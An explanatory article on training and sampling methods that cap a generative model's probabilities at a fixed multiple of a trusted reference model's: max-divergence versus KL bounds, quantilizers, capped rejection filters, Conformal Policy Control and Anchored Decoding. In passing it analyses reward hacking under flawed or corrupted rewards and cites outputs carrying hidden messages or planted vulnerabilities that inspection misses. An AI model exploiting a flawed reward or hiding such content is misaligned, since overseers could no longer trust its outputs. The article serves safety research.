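# Training procedures that enforce provable max-divergence bounds to a reference model

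## What does a max-divergence bound promise that an average one does not?

If a probability distribution P satisfies a max-divergence bound relative to a distribution Q, then every outcome, and every set of outcomes, is at most some fixed number of times as likely under P as under Q. The bounded quantity is the Rényi divergence of order infinity. Differential privacy, a widely used mathematical definition of privacy for data analysis, is based on it, and researchers have since applied the idea to generative AI. A powerful model may be hard to check, while people may have good reason to think that a second model, perhaps a weaker one, almost never does a certain terrible thing. A max-divergence bound relative to the second model keeps that behavior rare in the first, because the first can be at most a fixed number of times as likely to do it.

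Here, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. A policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, assigns probabilities to actions in the same way. For a fixed prompt, let P be the model's distribution and Q the distribution of a trusted reference model. We need to trust only that the reference makes some catastrophic output very rare, not that it is clever or helpful.

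Suppose the reference model Q assigns probability 10⁻⁹ to a catastrophe, such as a program that quietly disables a hospital's network. The maximum probability of this catastrophe under a model P that is "close" to Q depends greatly on what "close" means.

### Four measures of closeness

The likelihood ratio of an output y is P(y)/Q(y), its probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference. Three of the four measures below summarise the logarithms of these ratios.

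- Max-divergence takes the largest: D∞(P‖Q) = max over y of ln [P(y)/Q(y)].
- KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) takes the average over outputs that P produces: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)].
- KL divergence in the other direction averages over outputs that Q produces: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y)/P(y)].
- Total variation uses differences instead of ratios: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, which equals the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any event.

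With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) use different directions of KL divergence, and neither controls the max-divergence. Ordinary pretraining minimises log loss, the average of −ln P(y) over the training texts. Up to a constant that the model cannot affect, this is the KL divergence from the source of the data to the model, so a model trained on the reference's outputs ends up with a small KL(Q‖P). RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually adds a penalty on KL(P‖Q), where Q is the model before RLHF.

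### The event bound

Suppose the max-divergence from P to Q is at most k bits. Then P(y) ≤ 2^k · Q(y) for every single output y. Now take any set B of outputs and add up this inequality over its members:

P(B) = Σ P(y) ≤ Σ 2^k · Q(y) = 2^k · Q(B), with both sums over the y in B.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) calls this result an event bound. In the paper's application, B contains the outputs substantially similar to a copyrighted work, and the reference is a model trained without that work. The paper calls this set-up near access-freeness.

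The inequality holds for every set of outputs at once, so it holds for the set B of bad outputs even if nobody can list them, recognise one on sight or agree on a definition. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, build their approach to safety on this property, measuring risk as the probability of a set of unsafe outputs that "need not be known". Their motivating cases are an image that carries a secret message and a long program with a planted vulnerability. For both, they cite proofs that inspecting the output alone can fail to reveal the problem, however capable the inspector. A filter is of no use against such outputs, but a likelihood ratio may still help because it compares two probabilities and requires no judgement about the content.

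The converse also holds. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the largest ratio P(A)/Q(A) over all events A equals the largest ratio over single outputs (with the usual adjustments for continuous spaces). Requiring P(A) to stay within a fixed multiple of Q(A) for every possible bad set A is therefore equivalent to requiring a max-divergence bound, so no weaker condition is enough.

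The same sum also bounds expected harm. If each output y carries some harm c(y) ≥ 0, multiplying the inequality by c(y) before adding shows that the expected harm under P is at most 2^k times that under Q. Jessica Taylor proved a bound of this form for quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution's actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that an agent drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference, and one drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

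### What 0.01 nats buys

Back to the catastrophe with reference probability 10⁻⁹. Fix a budget of 0.01 nats, which sounds strict, and spend it under each definition.

If the max-divergence from the reference model is at most 0.01 nats, no outcome can be more than e^0.01 ≈ 1.01 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. A catastrophe that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference therefore has probability at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ under the trained model.

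With KL(P‖Q) at 0.01 nats, the worst model raises the probability of the catastrophe to some p and scales down everything else in proportion. Only two likelihood ratios then occur, and the divergence is

p ln(p / 10⁻⁹) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − 10⁻⁹)).

At p = 8 × 10⁻⁴, the first term is 8 × 10⁻⁴ × ln(800,000) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴ × 13.59 ≈ 0.0109, and the second is about −0.0008. Their sum, 0.0101, is slightly over budget, so the limit on p is just under 8 × 10⁻⁴. That is nearly one in a thousand, and about 800,000 times the reference model's probability.

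A KL bound is weak against rare catastrophes because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a forum post, proposes restraining a dangerous model by bounding its KL divergence from a harmless one. A reader comments that if an act has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the safe model, it adds only the logarithm of a trillion to the divergence. That is 27.6 nats if the model commits the act with certainty, and a small fraction of that if it does so only occasionally. A safer reference therefore hardly helps. If the reference probability of a catastrophe falls a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the highest probability that a KL bound of 0.01 nats allows falls only from about 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Under a max-divergence bound, the highest allowed probability also falls a thousandfold.

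KL(Q‖P) limits the catastrophe even less. It weights the catastrophe's term by the reference's probability, 10⁻⁹, so the term contributes practically nothing to the average. The rest of the divergence comes from the slight loss of probability on ordinary outputs and is about −ln(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%. The model can be about ten million times as likely as the reference to cause the catastrophe and still match it almost perfectly on the outputs that the reference produces. The bound would still allow a 1% chance of catastrophe if the reference never caused one.

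The two directions differ in this last respect. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives any probability to something Q rules out, so a finite bound keeps impossible outcomes impossible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prefer KL(P‖Q) to total variation for this reason. A total variation limit of 0.01 also allows a catastrophe with a probability of about 1%. The paper further proves that an agent maximising reward under a total variation limit makes only the reward-maximising actions more likely than they are under the reference, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If maximal reward is a symptom of something gone wrong, the agent becomes more likely to take the actions the limit should prevent.

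These are worst cases, and a typical model 0.01 nats away from its reference surely spreads the difference over thousands of harmless changes of wording. But an average bound does not rule out a catastrophe, and optimisation is good at finding atypical models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers a reward that is learned from data and therefore partly wrong. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty yields arbitrarily high real utility. Whether an average bound is adequate therefore depends on how the reward's errors are distributed, which the designers usually cannot see.

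### The additive δ

A popular compromise keeps the multiple but adds a small allowance:

P(B) ≤ e^ε · Q(B) + δ for every set B.

Differential privacy often uses this relaxed form, where P and Q are the distributions of a procedure's results with and without one person's record. This is partly because adding Gaussian noise to an answer, a standard way of protecting data, cannot satisfy the strict bound for any ε (Mironov, 2017, *Rényi Differential Privacy*).

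The relaxed inequality holds exactly when some distribution within total variation δ of P satisfies the strict one. A portion δ of P's probability may therefore go anywhere, as long as the rest satisfies the strict bound. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) describes a deliberately absurd procedure that picks a random fraction δ of the records in a confidential database and publishes them in full, which satisfies the relaxed definition even with ε = 0.

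An additive allowance δ can make the bound nearly useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference model, and take ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The trained model's probability is then limited to 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the reference probability. Almost all of that limit comes from δ, so a safer reference would barely lower it. The multiplicative factor e^ε matters little unless δ is smaller than the event's probability under the reference. The usual advice on choosing δ doesn't ensure this, because it comes from privacy research, where the aim is to keep the expected number of exposed records well below one. Privacy researchers therefore want δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of people in the database. With a million people, a δ of 10⁻⁸ would fit that advice but would still be ten times the probability of the catastrophe.

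Canonne adds that the algorithms people use do not fail this way. Mironov similarly distinguishes two kinds of failure that δ can cover. The bound may weaken gradually, with increasingly large likelihood ratios occurring at increasingly small probabilities, or it may fail completely. A single (ε, δ) pair does not distinguish between these cases, so judging whether a particular mechanism is safe also requires knowing how its likelihood ratios behave in the tail.

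Vyas and colleagues show that a KL bound of k bits also bounds the probability of any event, provided that the log likelihood ratio rarely strays far from its average. The event's probability under the trained model is then at most 2^((1+ε)k) times its probability under the reference model, plus δ. Here ε is the permitted relative deviation from the average, and δ is the probability of a larger deviation. This bound may be good enough for limiting the copying of a long text, but it cannot certify that an event's probability is below δ.

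### Between the average and the maximum

KL divergence and max-divergence are two members of one family. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence D_α(P‖Q) normally tends to KL(P‖Q) as α falls to 1, and to the max-divergence as α grows. A higher α gives more weight to the largest ratios P(y)/Q(y). van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as α rises, so a bound at any order implies the same bound at every lower order. At order 2, D₂ = ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))²/Q(y) is the chi-squared divergence.

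The order of the divergence makes no difference when P is Q restricted to some set A, but it matters a great deal in nearly all other cases. Under such a restriction, every likelihood ratio inside A is 1/Q(A), so the average equals the maximum and every order gives −ln Q(A). For example, a quantilizer that draws from exactly the top tenth of its reference has a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats at every order.

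Mironov's general guarantee at finite order is that if D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P(B) ≤ (e^ε · Q(B))^((α−1)/α). At order 2 the exponent is one half, so the bound is about the square root of the reference probability, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the running example. A direct calculation with two outcomes gives a tighter limit, p ≈ √((e^0.01 − 1) × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The same calculation at other orders gives the following limits.

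| Quantity held to 0.01 | Largest probability of the catastrophe | Multiple of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 × 10⁻² | 10,000,000 |
| KL(reference‖model) | 1 × 10⁻² | 10,000,000 |
| KL(model‖reference), order 1 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 790,000 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,200 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 |
| Rényi, order 100 | 1.24 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 |
| Max-divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 |

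For an event of this rarity, a bound at order 10 is nearly as good as a bound on the maximum. But at any finite order, the factor by which the trained model's probability can exceed the reference probability grows without limit as the event gets rarer. At order 10, the factor is about 12.5 for a catastrophe with reference probability 10⁻¹². Only a bound at order infinity gives a single factor that holds for every event.

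These intermediate orders are useful in alignment research. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends that RLHF replace its KL penalty on individual actions with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there. Optimising an imperfect reward with that penalty gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. The bound is useful, but it concerns average performance and does not cap the probability of an arbitrary bad event at a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016), Taylor, writing as jessicata, considered agents that maximise a score minus a multiple of D_α from a human-like reference. Order 1 gives the rule that multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of the score, and order infinity gives a quantilizer.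 She warned that at orders in between, the agent may give some outputs far more probability than the reference does.

### Processing and chains

Max-divergence has two further properties that make it convenient to build with.

Processing an output cannot increase the max-divergence. Let A(z|y) be the probability that output y leads to consequence z. If P(y) ≤ M · Q(y) for every y, then multiplying by A(z|y) and summing over y shows that the probability of z is also at most M times its probability under the reference. The bound therefore also covers catastrophes that happen after a computer runs the program or a reader follows the advice, provided the computer or reader responds to a given output in the same way whichever model produced it. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this data processing inequality for Rényi divergence of every order, including KL. It also justifies grouping all outputs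 into "catastrophe" and "everything else" in the calculations above. Grouping is a kind of processing, so no other arrangement of the probabilities could have made catastrophe more likely under the same limit on divergence.

Max-divergences also add along a chain. If P(y) ≤ M₁ · Q(y) and Q(y) ≤ M₂ · R(y), then P(y) ≤ M₁M₂ · R(y), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

D∞(P‖R) ≤ D∞(P‖Q) + D∞(Q‖R).

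Max-divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not. If R gives the catastrophe probability 10⁻⁹, a model Q with KL(Q‖R) = 0.01 nats can raise it to about 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. A third model P with KL(P‖Q) = 0.01 nats can then raise it to about 7.4 × 10⁻³. KL(P‖R) is then 0.11 nats, more than five times the sum of the two steps. Two max-divergence steps of 0.01 nats would allow a probability of at most 1.02 × 10⁻⁹.

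Cohen and colleagues give a starker example. A trusted policy never takes a certain action, a base policy trained to imitate it takes that action with a small probability, and a proposed policy is identical to the base policy. The KL divergence is zero from proposed to base and tiny from trusted to base, which is the direction that imitation training controls, but it is infinite from proposed to trusted. This matters whenever the available reference is only a learned copy of what people trust, since a learned imitator ordinarily has no max-divergence bound to the human it imitates. Mironov gives a weak triangle inequality for finite orders above 1, but it requires bounds on the two intermediate divergences at higher orders than the divergence it bounds.

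### The ratio and the reference

A max-divergence bound guarantees that the model's risk is at most a fixed multiple of the reference model's risk. A theorem can establish that multiple, but not the reference's risk, which depends on the particular model and prompt. If some prompt makes the reference misbehave half the time, a max-divergence of 0.01 nats allows the other model to misbehave up to 50.5% of the time.

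Vyas and colleagues discuss a harmless version of this. If a prompt contains a copyrighted text and asks for it to be printed, a reference model will print it even if its training data lacked the text, so the bound places no real restriction on the other model. They regard this as the right outcome for copyright, because the copying doesn't result from training on the work. That would not be reassuring if the output could cause a catastrophe. Kalai and colleagues accept a corresponding limit for their method, which combines several models. If all of the models produce unsafe outputs on a prompt, the combination will too. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of reference distribution.

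The ratio bound holds even if nobody knows what the bad set is, but testing the reference directly requires someone to recognise bad outputs. Even with perfect recognition, showing by sampling alone that the probability of a bad output is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion samples with no bad outputs, for 95% confidence on each prompt of interest. Trust in a reference therefore has to come mostly from how it was made. In the copyright case, for example, the reference could not have memorised a work that was missing from its training data.

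## How can a model be capped at a multiple of a reference model's probability?

The simplest way to enforce a max-divergence bound leaves the strong model as it is and filters its outputs. Let P be the strong model's distribution for a given prompt, Q the reference model's, and M the cap, the largest likelihood ratio to allow. The filter has three steps:

1. Draw an output y from P.
2. Compute P(y) and Q(y), the probabilities that the two models give it.
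3. Accept y with probability min(1, M·Q(y)/P(y)).

The filter always accepts an output y whose likelihood ratio P(y)/Q(y) is at most M, and it accepts one whose ratio is 2M half the time. Multiplying P(y) by the acceptance probability gives the chance that y is drawn and accepted, which is min(P(y), M·Q(y)). On a single draw, no output gets through with more than M times its reference probability. The filter uses only P(y) and Q(y) for the drawn output, which the two language models can compute, so there is no need to sum over all possible texts.

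### What to do after a rejection

The guarantee depends on what happens when an output is rejected. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, one ordinary and one rare. The model P gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference Q gives them 0.99 and 0.01, so without a cap the rare output is 50 times as likely under P as under Q. With M = 5, the ordinary output always passes, and the rare one passes with probability 5 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.1. A single draw therefore produces the ordinary output 50% of the time, the rare output 5% of the time, and a rejection 45% of the time.

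| After a rejection | Probability of the rare output | Multiple of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw until something passes | 0.05/0.55 = 0.0909 | 9.1 |
| Draw once from the reference | 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0545 | 5.45 |
| Abstain | 0.05 | 5 |

Redrawing loosens the cap because it renormalises. The probabilities of the accepted outputs add up to 0.55, and repeating the draw until one passes divides each of them by 0.55. In general, if a fraction Z of draws pass, redrawing turns a cap of M into a cap of M/Z. In the extreme case, a strong model always produces the same catastrophic output, which has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference. Each draw then passes with probability 5 × 10⁻⁹, but a sampler that redraws until one passes eventually outputs it with probability 1. The CP-k algorithm of Vyas and colleagues, which uses models trained on disjoint data as its references, also redraws,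 so its cap loosens by the same factor of 1/Z.

Falling back on the reference model adds at most an output's reference probability to its total, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds M + 1. Running the filter at M − 1 therefore caps the ratio at M. Abstaining instead needs no correction, but the bound doesn't cover the abstention itself, so declining to answer must be safe. The bound also assumes that nobody retries after an abstention. In the example, one retry raises the rare output to 7.25 times its reference probability, and unlimited retries return it to 9.1 times.

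Redrawing can also meet the cap exactly if the filter uses a lower threshold. With 2.63 in place of 5, the rare output passes on 2.63% of draws and the ordinary one on 50%. After renormalisation they have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so the rare output is at exactly five times its reference probability. The resulting distribution has the form

C(y) = min(c · P(y), M · Q(y)),

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the strong model's probabilities are scaled up before the ceiling applies, and nothing remains to divide afterwards. A suitable c exists if the outputs that P can produce have a total probability of at least 1/M under Q. Otherwise no distribution over those outputs can meet the cap.

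### The most reward under a given cap

Taylor's quantilizers can be used when a designer has a reference model and a reward function that scores how desirable outputs are, but no strong model yet. They search for high-scoring outputs while capping each output's probability at a multiple of its probability under the reference model. The abstract published by MIRI motivates this with the example of a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, which may crash the market because its score doesn't account for crashes.

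A quantilizer with fraction f ranks the outputs of the reference distribution Q by reward, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under Q add up to f, and samples from that portion in proportion to Q. Suppose Q gives four outputs, from best to worst, the probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and f = 0.1. All of the best output's probability is kept, and it rises tenfold to 0.5. Only 0.05 of the second output's probability is kept before the total reaches f, so its probability also becomes 0.5, about 3.3 times its reference probability. The last two get zero probability. If several outputs tie at the threshold, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining part of f among them in proportion to Q. In every case, an output's probability is at most 1/f times its reference probability.

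No distribution under the same cap has a higher expected reward than the quantilizer with f = 1/M. To prove this, let G be that quantilizer, let r(y) be the reward of y, and let t be the reward at G's threshold. Let R be any distribution with R(y) ≤ M · Q(y) for every y.

- Where r(y) > t, G(y) equals M · Q(y), the most that the cap allows, so G(y) − R(y) is at least zero.
- Where r(y) < t, G(y) is zero, so G(y) − R(y) is at most zero.

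In both cases the product (G(y) − R(y)) · (r(y) − t) is at least zero, and where r(y) = t it is exactly zero. Summing over all outputs shows that G's expected reward minus R's is at least t · (ΣG(y) − ΣR(y)), which is zero because both distributions sum to 1. So G's expected reward is at least as high as R's. This is also why the agent that jessicata considered, which trades its score against max-divergence, is a quantilizer. Whatever max-divergence the agent chooses, quantilizing gives the highest expected score at that level.

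The proof assumes that the observed reward is the true reward. If the highest-ranked outputs score well by mistake, a quantilizer will raise their probability as far as the cap allows. However, it spreads its choice over everything in the top fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that in effect divides its time evenly among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. If q of N such states are corrupt and have zero true reward, the agent's average true reward is still at least δ(1 − q/N). With δ = 0.9, 1,000 qualifying states and 10 corrupt ones, this bound is 0.891. An agent that seeks only the highest observed reward may choose a corrupt state and earn no true reward.

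Best-of-n sampling is simpler and already common with language models. It draws n outputs from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return y only if at least one of the n draws was y, which has probability at most n · Q(y), so the likelihood ratio is at most n. Best-of-16, for example, has a max-divergence of at most 4 bits. This argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the bound holds even if the scorer is faulty or malicious, as long as it can only choose among the n draws.

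With the same cap, best-of-n produces lower-scoring outputs on average than a quantilizer does. When there are very many possible outputs, an output that scores higher than a fraction u of the reference's outputs has a likelihood ratio of n · uⁿ⁻¹, which approaches n only for the highest-scoring outputs. The average output of best-of-10 scores higher than 91% of the reference's outputs, compared with 95% for a quantilizer with the same cap of 10. Neither method helps much when the reference almost never succeeds, as in jessicata's example of an imitator of human Sudoku players that rarely completes a puzzle.

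### Setting the cap from data

All these methods need a value for M. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, derive one from a quantity that users may find easier to state, the highest average loss they will accept, α. The loss measures how badly an action violates some constraint, on a scale from 0 to a maximum B. It might be 1 for a protein sequence that cells cannot produce and 0 for one that they can. The method starts from a safe policy, whose average loss is already at most α, and goes as follows:

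1. Run the safe policy, record its actions and their losses, and set some of these records aside for calibration.
2. Train an optimised policy by any method.
3. For a threshold β, form the capped policy, whose probabilities are proportional to min(P(y), β · Q(y)). Here P is the optimised policy and Q the safe one. A β near zero gives back the safe policy, and a very large β gives back the optimised one.
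4. Estimate the capped policy's average loss without running it. Weight each calibration record by how likely its action is under the capped policy, divided by how likely it was under the policy that produced it, and take the weighted average of the losses.
5. Include in that average one imaginary action with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
6. Begin with the smallest β and raise it step by step. Stop when the estimated loss first exceeds α, and keep the last β that passed.
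7. Deploy the capped policy by accepting and rejecting draws, and redraw after each rejection.

An agent that estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Steps 5 and 6 compensate for this by counting an imaginary worst case and searching upward from the safe end. Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's average loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) · ε, where ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one calibration record were different. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The proof assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

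One of the three main experiments tests only the calibration rule, with no capped policy. It removes individual claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, aiming to keep the average share of false claims among those that remain below a target. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below the target at each of 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, and often many more.

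The second experiment uses the cap. A model chooses which records to learn from next in datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, and an artificial rule makes some records off limits. The capped policy started with 48 records and chose 10 more. It kept violations at the 20% target while its prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without a cap.

In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 tokens for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. The researchers improved it over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method with a built-in KL penalty. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept that share near the level the researchers chose, and targets above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because fewer attempts were wasted.

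These tolerances are far larger than the probabilities that matter for catastrophes. The theorem concerns the average of a measured loss over random situations and calibration data, and Prinster and colleagues note that it is less informative about any particular case. A catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹ under the safe policy will almost certainly be absent from a few thousand calibration records, and even if it were present, it would make no difference unless the loss registered it. The imaginary action offers some protection in principle. With 1,000 records from the safe policy, α = 0.1 and B = 1, it typically limits the largest weight, and so the likelihood ratio, to about 111. But in practice the method estimates the largest weight from a sample of outputs, which can miss the rare output that matters.

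The deployed policy still satisfies a max-divergence bound relative to the safe policy. Because it redraws after a rejection, the cap is β divided by the acceptance rate, so a β of 3 with 20% of draws accepted gives a cap of 15. The bound also covers unmeasured events, but its size is a by-product of the calibration, and the user must check separately whether it is small enough.

### Capping one token at a time

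Filtering whole outputs works poorly for long texts because small differences between two language models multiply from token to token. The likelihood ratio of a full page is often enormous, so the filter rejects nearly every draw. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the strong model's distribution before each token, with the aim of preventing it from reproducing copyrighted books. The strong model is an ordinary language model that may have memorised protected works. The reference, which the paper calls the safe model, has trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

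At each step the method looks for the next-token distribution closest to the strong model's, among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. If P and Q are now the two models' next-token distributions, the solution is a weighted geometric mean:

C(y) = Q(y)^(1−w) · P(y)^w / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a short numerical search finds the largest value that the budget allows. If the strong model is already within budget, w is 1 and nothing changes.

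The method saves any budget it doesn't use on easy tokens for later ones where the models disagree more. It also starts in debt if the prompt looks memorised, judging this by the five prompt tokens with the highest probability under the strong model relative to the safe one. The debt keeps the first generated tokens close to the safe model, which matters because copying tends to begin early in a continuation. For models with different tokenizers, He and colleagues provide a byte-level version.

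He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and on requests for biographies. They used six measures of copying to calculate how much of the gap between the strong and the safe model each method closes, and counted closing 75% of it as high protection. The table gives the best results at that level. Factuality is the share of claims in the biographies that web searches support. Another language model scored fluency from 1 to 5.

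| Safe model | Strong model | Factuality: safe model alone | Factuality: best rival method | Factuality: Anchored Decoding | Fluency: Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 4.27 |
| Comma 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 4.30 |
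| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 4.43 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 4.46 |

Llama 3.1 70B on its own scores about 0.52 for factuality, so the protection barely reduced its factuality on this test. For the first pair, a budget of 1.5 nats per token cut the average longest run of copied words from 10.7 to 1.7, the same as for the safe model. At that budget, the combination passed 48.8% of a set of programming tests, compared with 50.6% for the strong model and 1.8% for the safe one. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the strong model alone.

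The formal guarantee behind these results is a bound on KL divergence. Because KL divergence is an average, a bound on it can still let an output that is rare under the reference model become much more likely. In the earlier example with two outputs, the KL divergence from P to Q is 1.614 nats. Limiting it to ln 5, or 1.609 nats, barely changes P and leaves the rare output at 49.9 times its reference probability, while a max-divergence limit of ln 5 caps it at 5 times.

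An appendix by He and colleagues gives a version with a max-divergence limit of k nats per token. Its solution is min(c · P(y), e^k · Q(y)), which has the same form as the capped distribution above, and a simple search finds c. They prove that, of all the distributions the limit allows, this one is also the closest to the strong model in max-divergence. When they compared the two versions on TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, the max-divergence version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but worse factuality.

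The KL version is the default because courts judge copyright infringement by substantial similarity, which seldom depends on one improbable token. For a harm that would be catastrophic even once, the max-divergence version is appropriate. Even then, the per-token limits add up, so a limit of 1.5 nats on each of 200 tokens allows a max-divergence of 300 nats for the whole text.

### Why training penalties do not enforce a cap

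All these methods act when the model generates its output. Developers would find it more convenient to train a model that stays under the cap without them. The usual training methods discourage a model from moving far from a reference model, but none enforces a limit on the likelihood ratio.

With a KL penalty of strength γ, training ideally gives each output y a probability proportional to Q(y) · e^(r(y)/γ). *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes how to sample from this distribution by drawing outputs from Q and accepting or rejecting them. This resembles the capped filter, but the chance of acceptance depends on the reward, and the likelihood ratio has no preset limit. Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference, and a flawed reward function scores it one point above everything else. With γ = 0.05, its weight relative to other outputs grows by a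 factor of e²⁰, or about 490 million, and its probability rises to about one third.

Penalising the largest likelihood ratio directly doesn't solve the problem either, because training can only estimate that maximum from samples. The estimate jessicata proposed is the largest ratio in a batch of the model's own outputs. If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁴, its likelihood ratio is 100,000, yet nine out of ten batches of 1,000 outputs will not contain it. Penalties can also fail on common events. In the DPO experiment of Prinster and colleagues, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% despite the penalty.

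Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF, does not cap a model at a multiple of a fixed reference model's probability, although it clips likelihood ratios, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Its ratio compares the current policy with the version that generated the latest batch of data. That version changes during training, so a hundred updates that each raise a probability by a factor of 1.2 multiply it by about 83 million.

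The clip doesn't strictly limit the ratio within one update either. Once a sampled action's ratio passes the limit in the rewarded direction, PPO stops pushing it further, but updates for other actions can still move it because all actions depend on the same weights. PPO doesn't compute a ratio for actions that never appear in a batch, so it can't clip them. With language models, the clip usually applies to each token separately, so the ratio for a whole text can be far larger.

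### Distilling a capped sampler

A new model can also be trained to imitate a large number of outputs from a filter that enforces the cap. This form of distillation would remove the need to run two models, but it would not guarantee that the new model obeys the cap. Training on samples controls only the KL divergence from the filter to the new model, the direction that limits the probability of rare outputs least. If the cap holds a catastrophic output to a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹, a million training examples will almost certainly not include it, and a new model that makes it 2,000 times as likely does worse on the training objective by only about 10⁻⁵ nats per example.

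Abstentions cause a second problem if the developers leave them out of the training data, because the remaining examples then follow the renormalised distribution. In the example with two outputs, even a perfect imitator would give the rare output 9.1 times its reference probability instead of 5. Training the new model to abstain as often as the filter did avoids this error, but the new model's largest likelihood ratio still has no bound.

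Distillation can still save computation if the filter stays in place. The new model replaces P, and more of its outputs should pass the filter because it was trained on outputs that passed. The cap holds even if the new model imitates those outputs badly, since the filter checks each new output against the reference. But the developers must keep running the reference model, and anyone who obtains only the new model's weights has no guarantee that the cap holds.

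## How does combining models trained on disjoint data give a bound?

The filters in the previous section need a reference model that people already trust, and choosing training data carefully can produce one. A model that has never seen a certain novel can serve as the reference for that novel, even if it has other faults. Near access-freeness (NAF), the copyright framework of Vyas and colleagues, requires such a reference for each protected work.

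### From copyright law to a definition

A plaintiff claiming copyright infringement in the United States must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's output is substantially similar to its original elements. NAF addresses both requirements. For access, a function assigns each protected work C a "safe" model trained without C. For similarity, the deployed model must diverge from that safe model by at most k bits on every prompt, for every C. If the divergence is max-divergence, the event bound implies that the deployed model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce output substantially similar to C.

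A longer work allows a larger k, because the chance that a model reproduces an unseen text by luck shrinks exponentially with the text's length. A chapter of a novel therefore allows a much larger k than a haiku does.

The most literal way to get a safe model for a protected work C is leave-one-out, which means deleting C from the data and retraining. This takes a separate training run for every protected work, which is impractical for a dataset with millions of them. Sharding needs only two runs. The developer splits the data into two disjoint shards and trains a model on each, q₁ and q₂. If each work occurs in only one training example, at least one shard lacks it, and the model trained on that shard serves as the safe model for that work. A combined model that stays within k bits of both q₁ and q₂ is therefore k-NAF for every work, and the developer doesn't need to know which shard holds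 which work.

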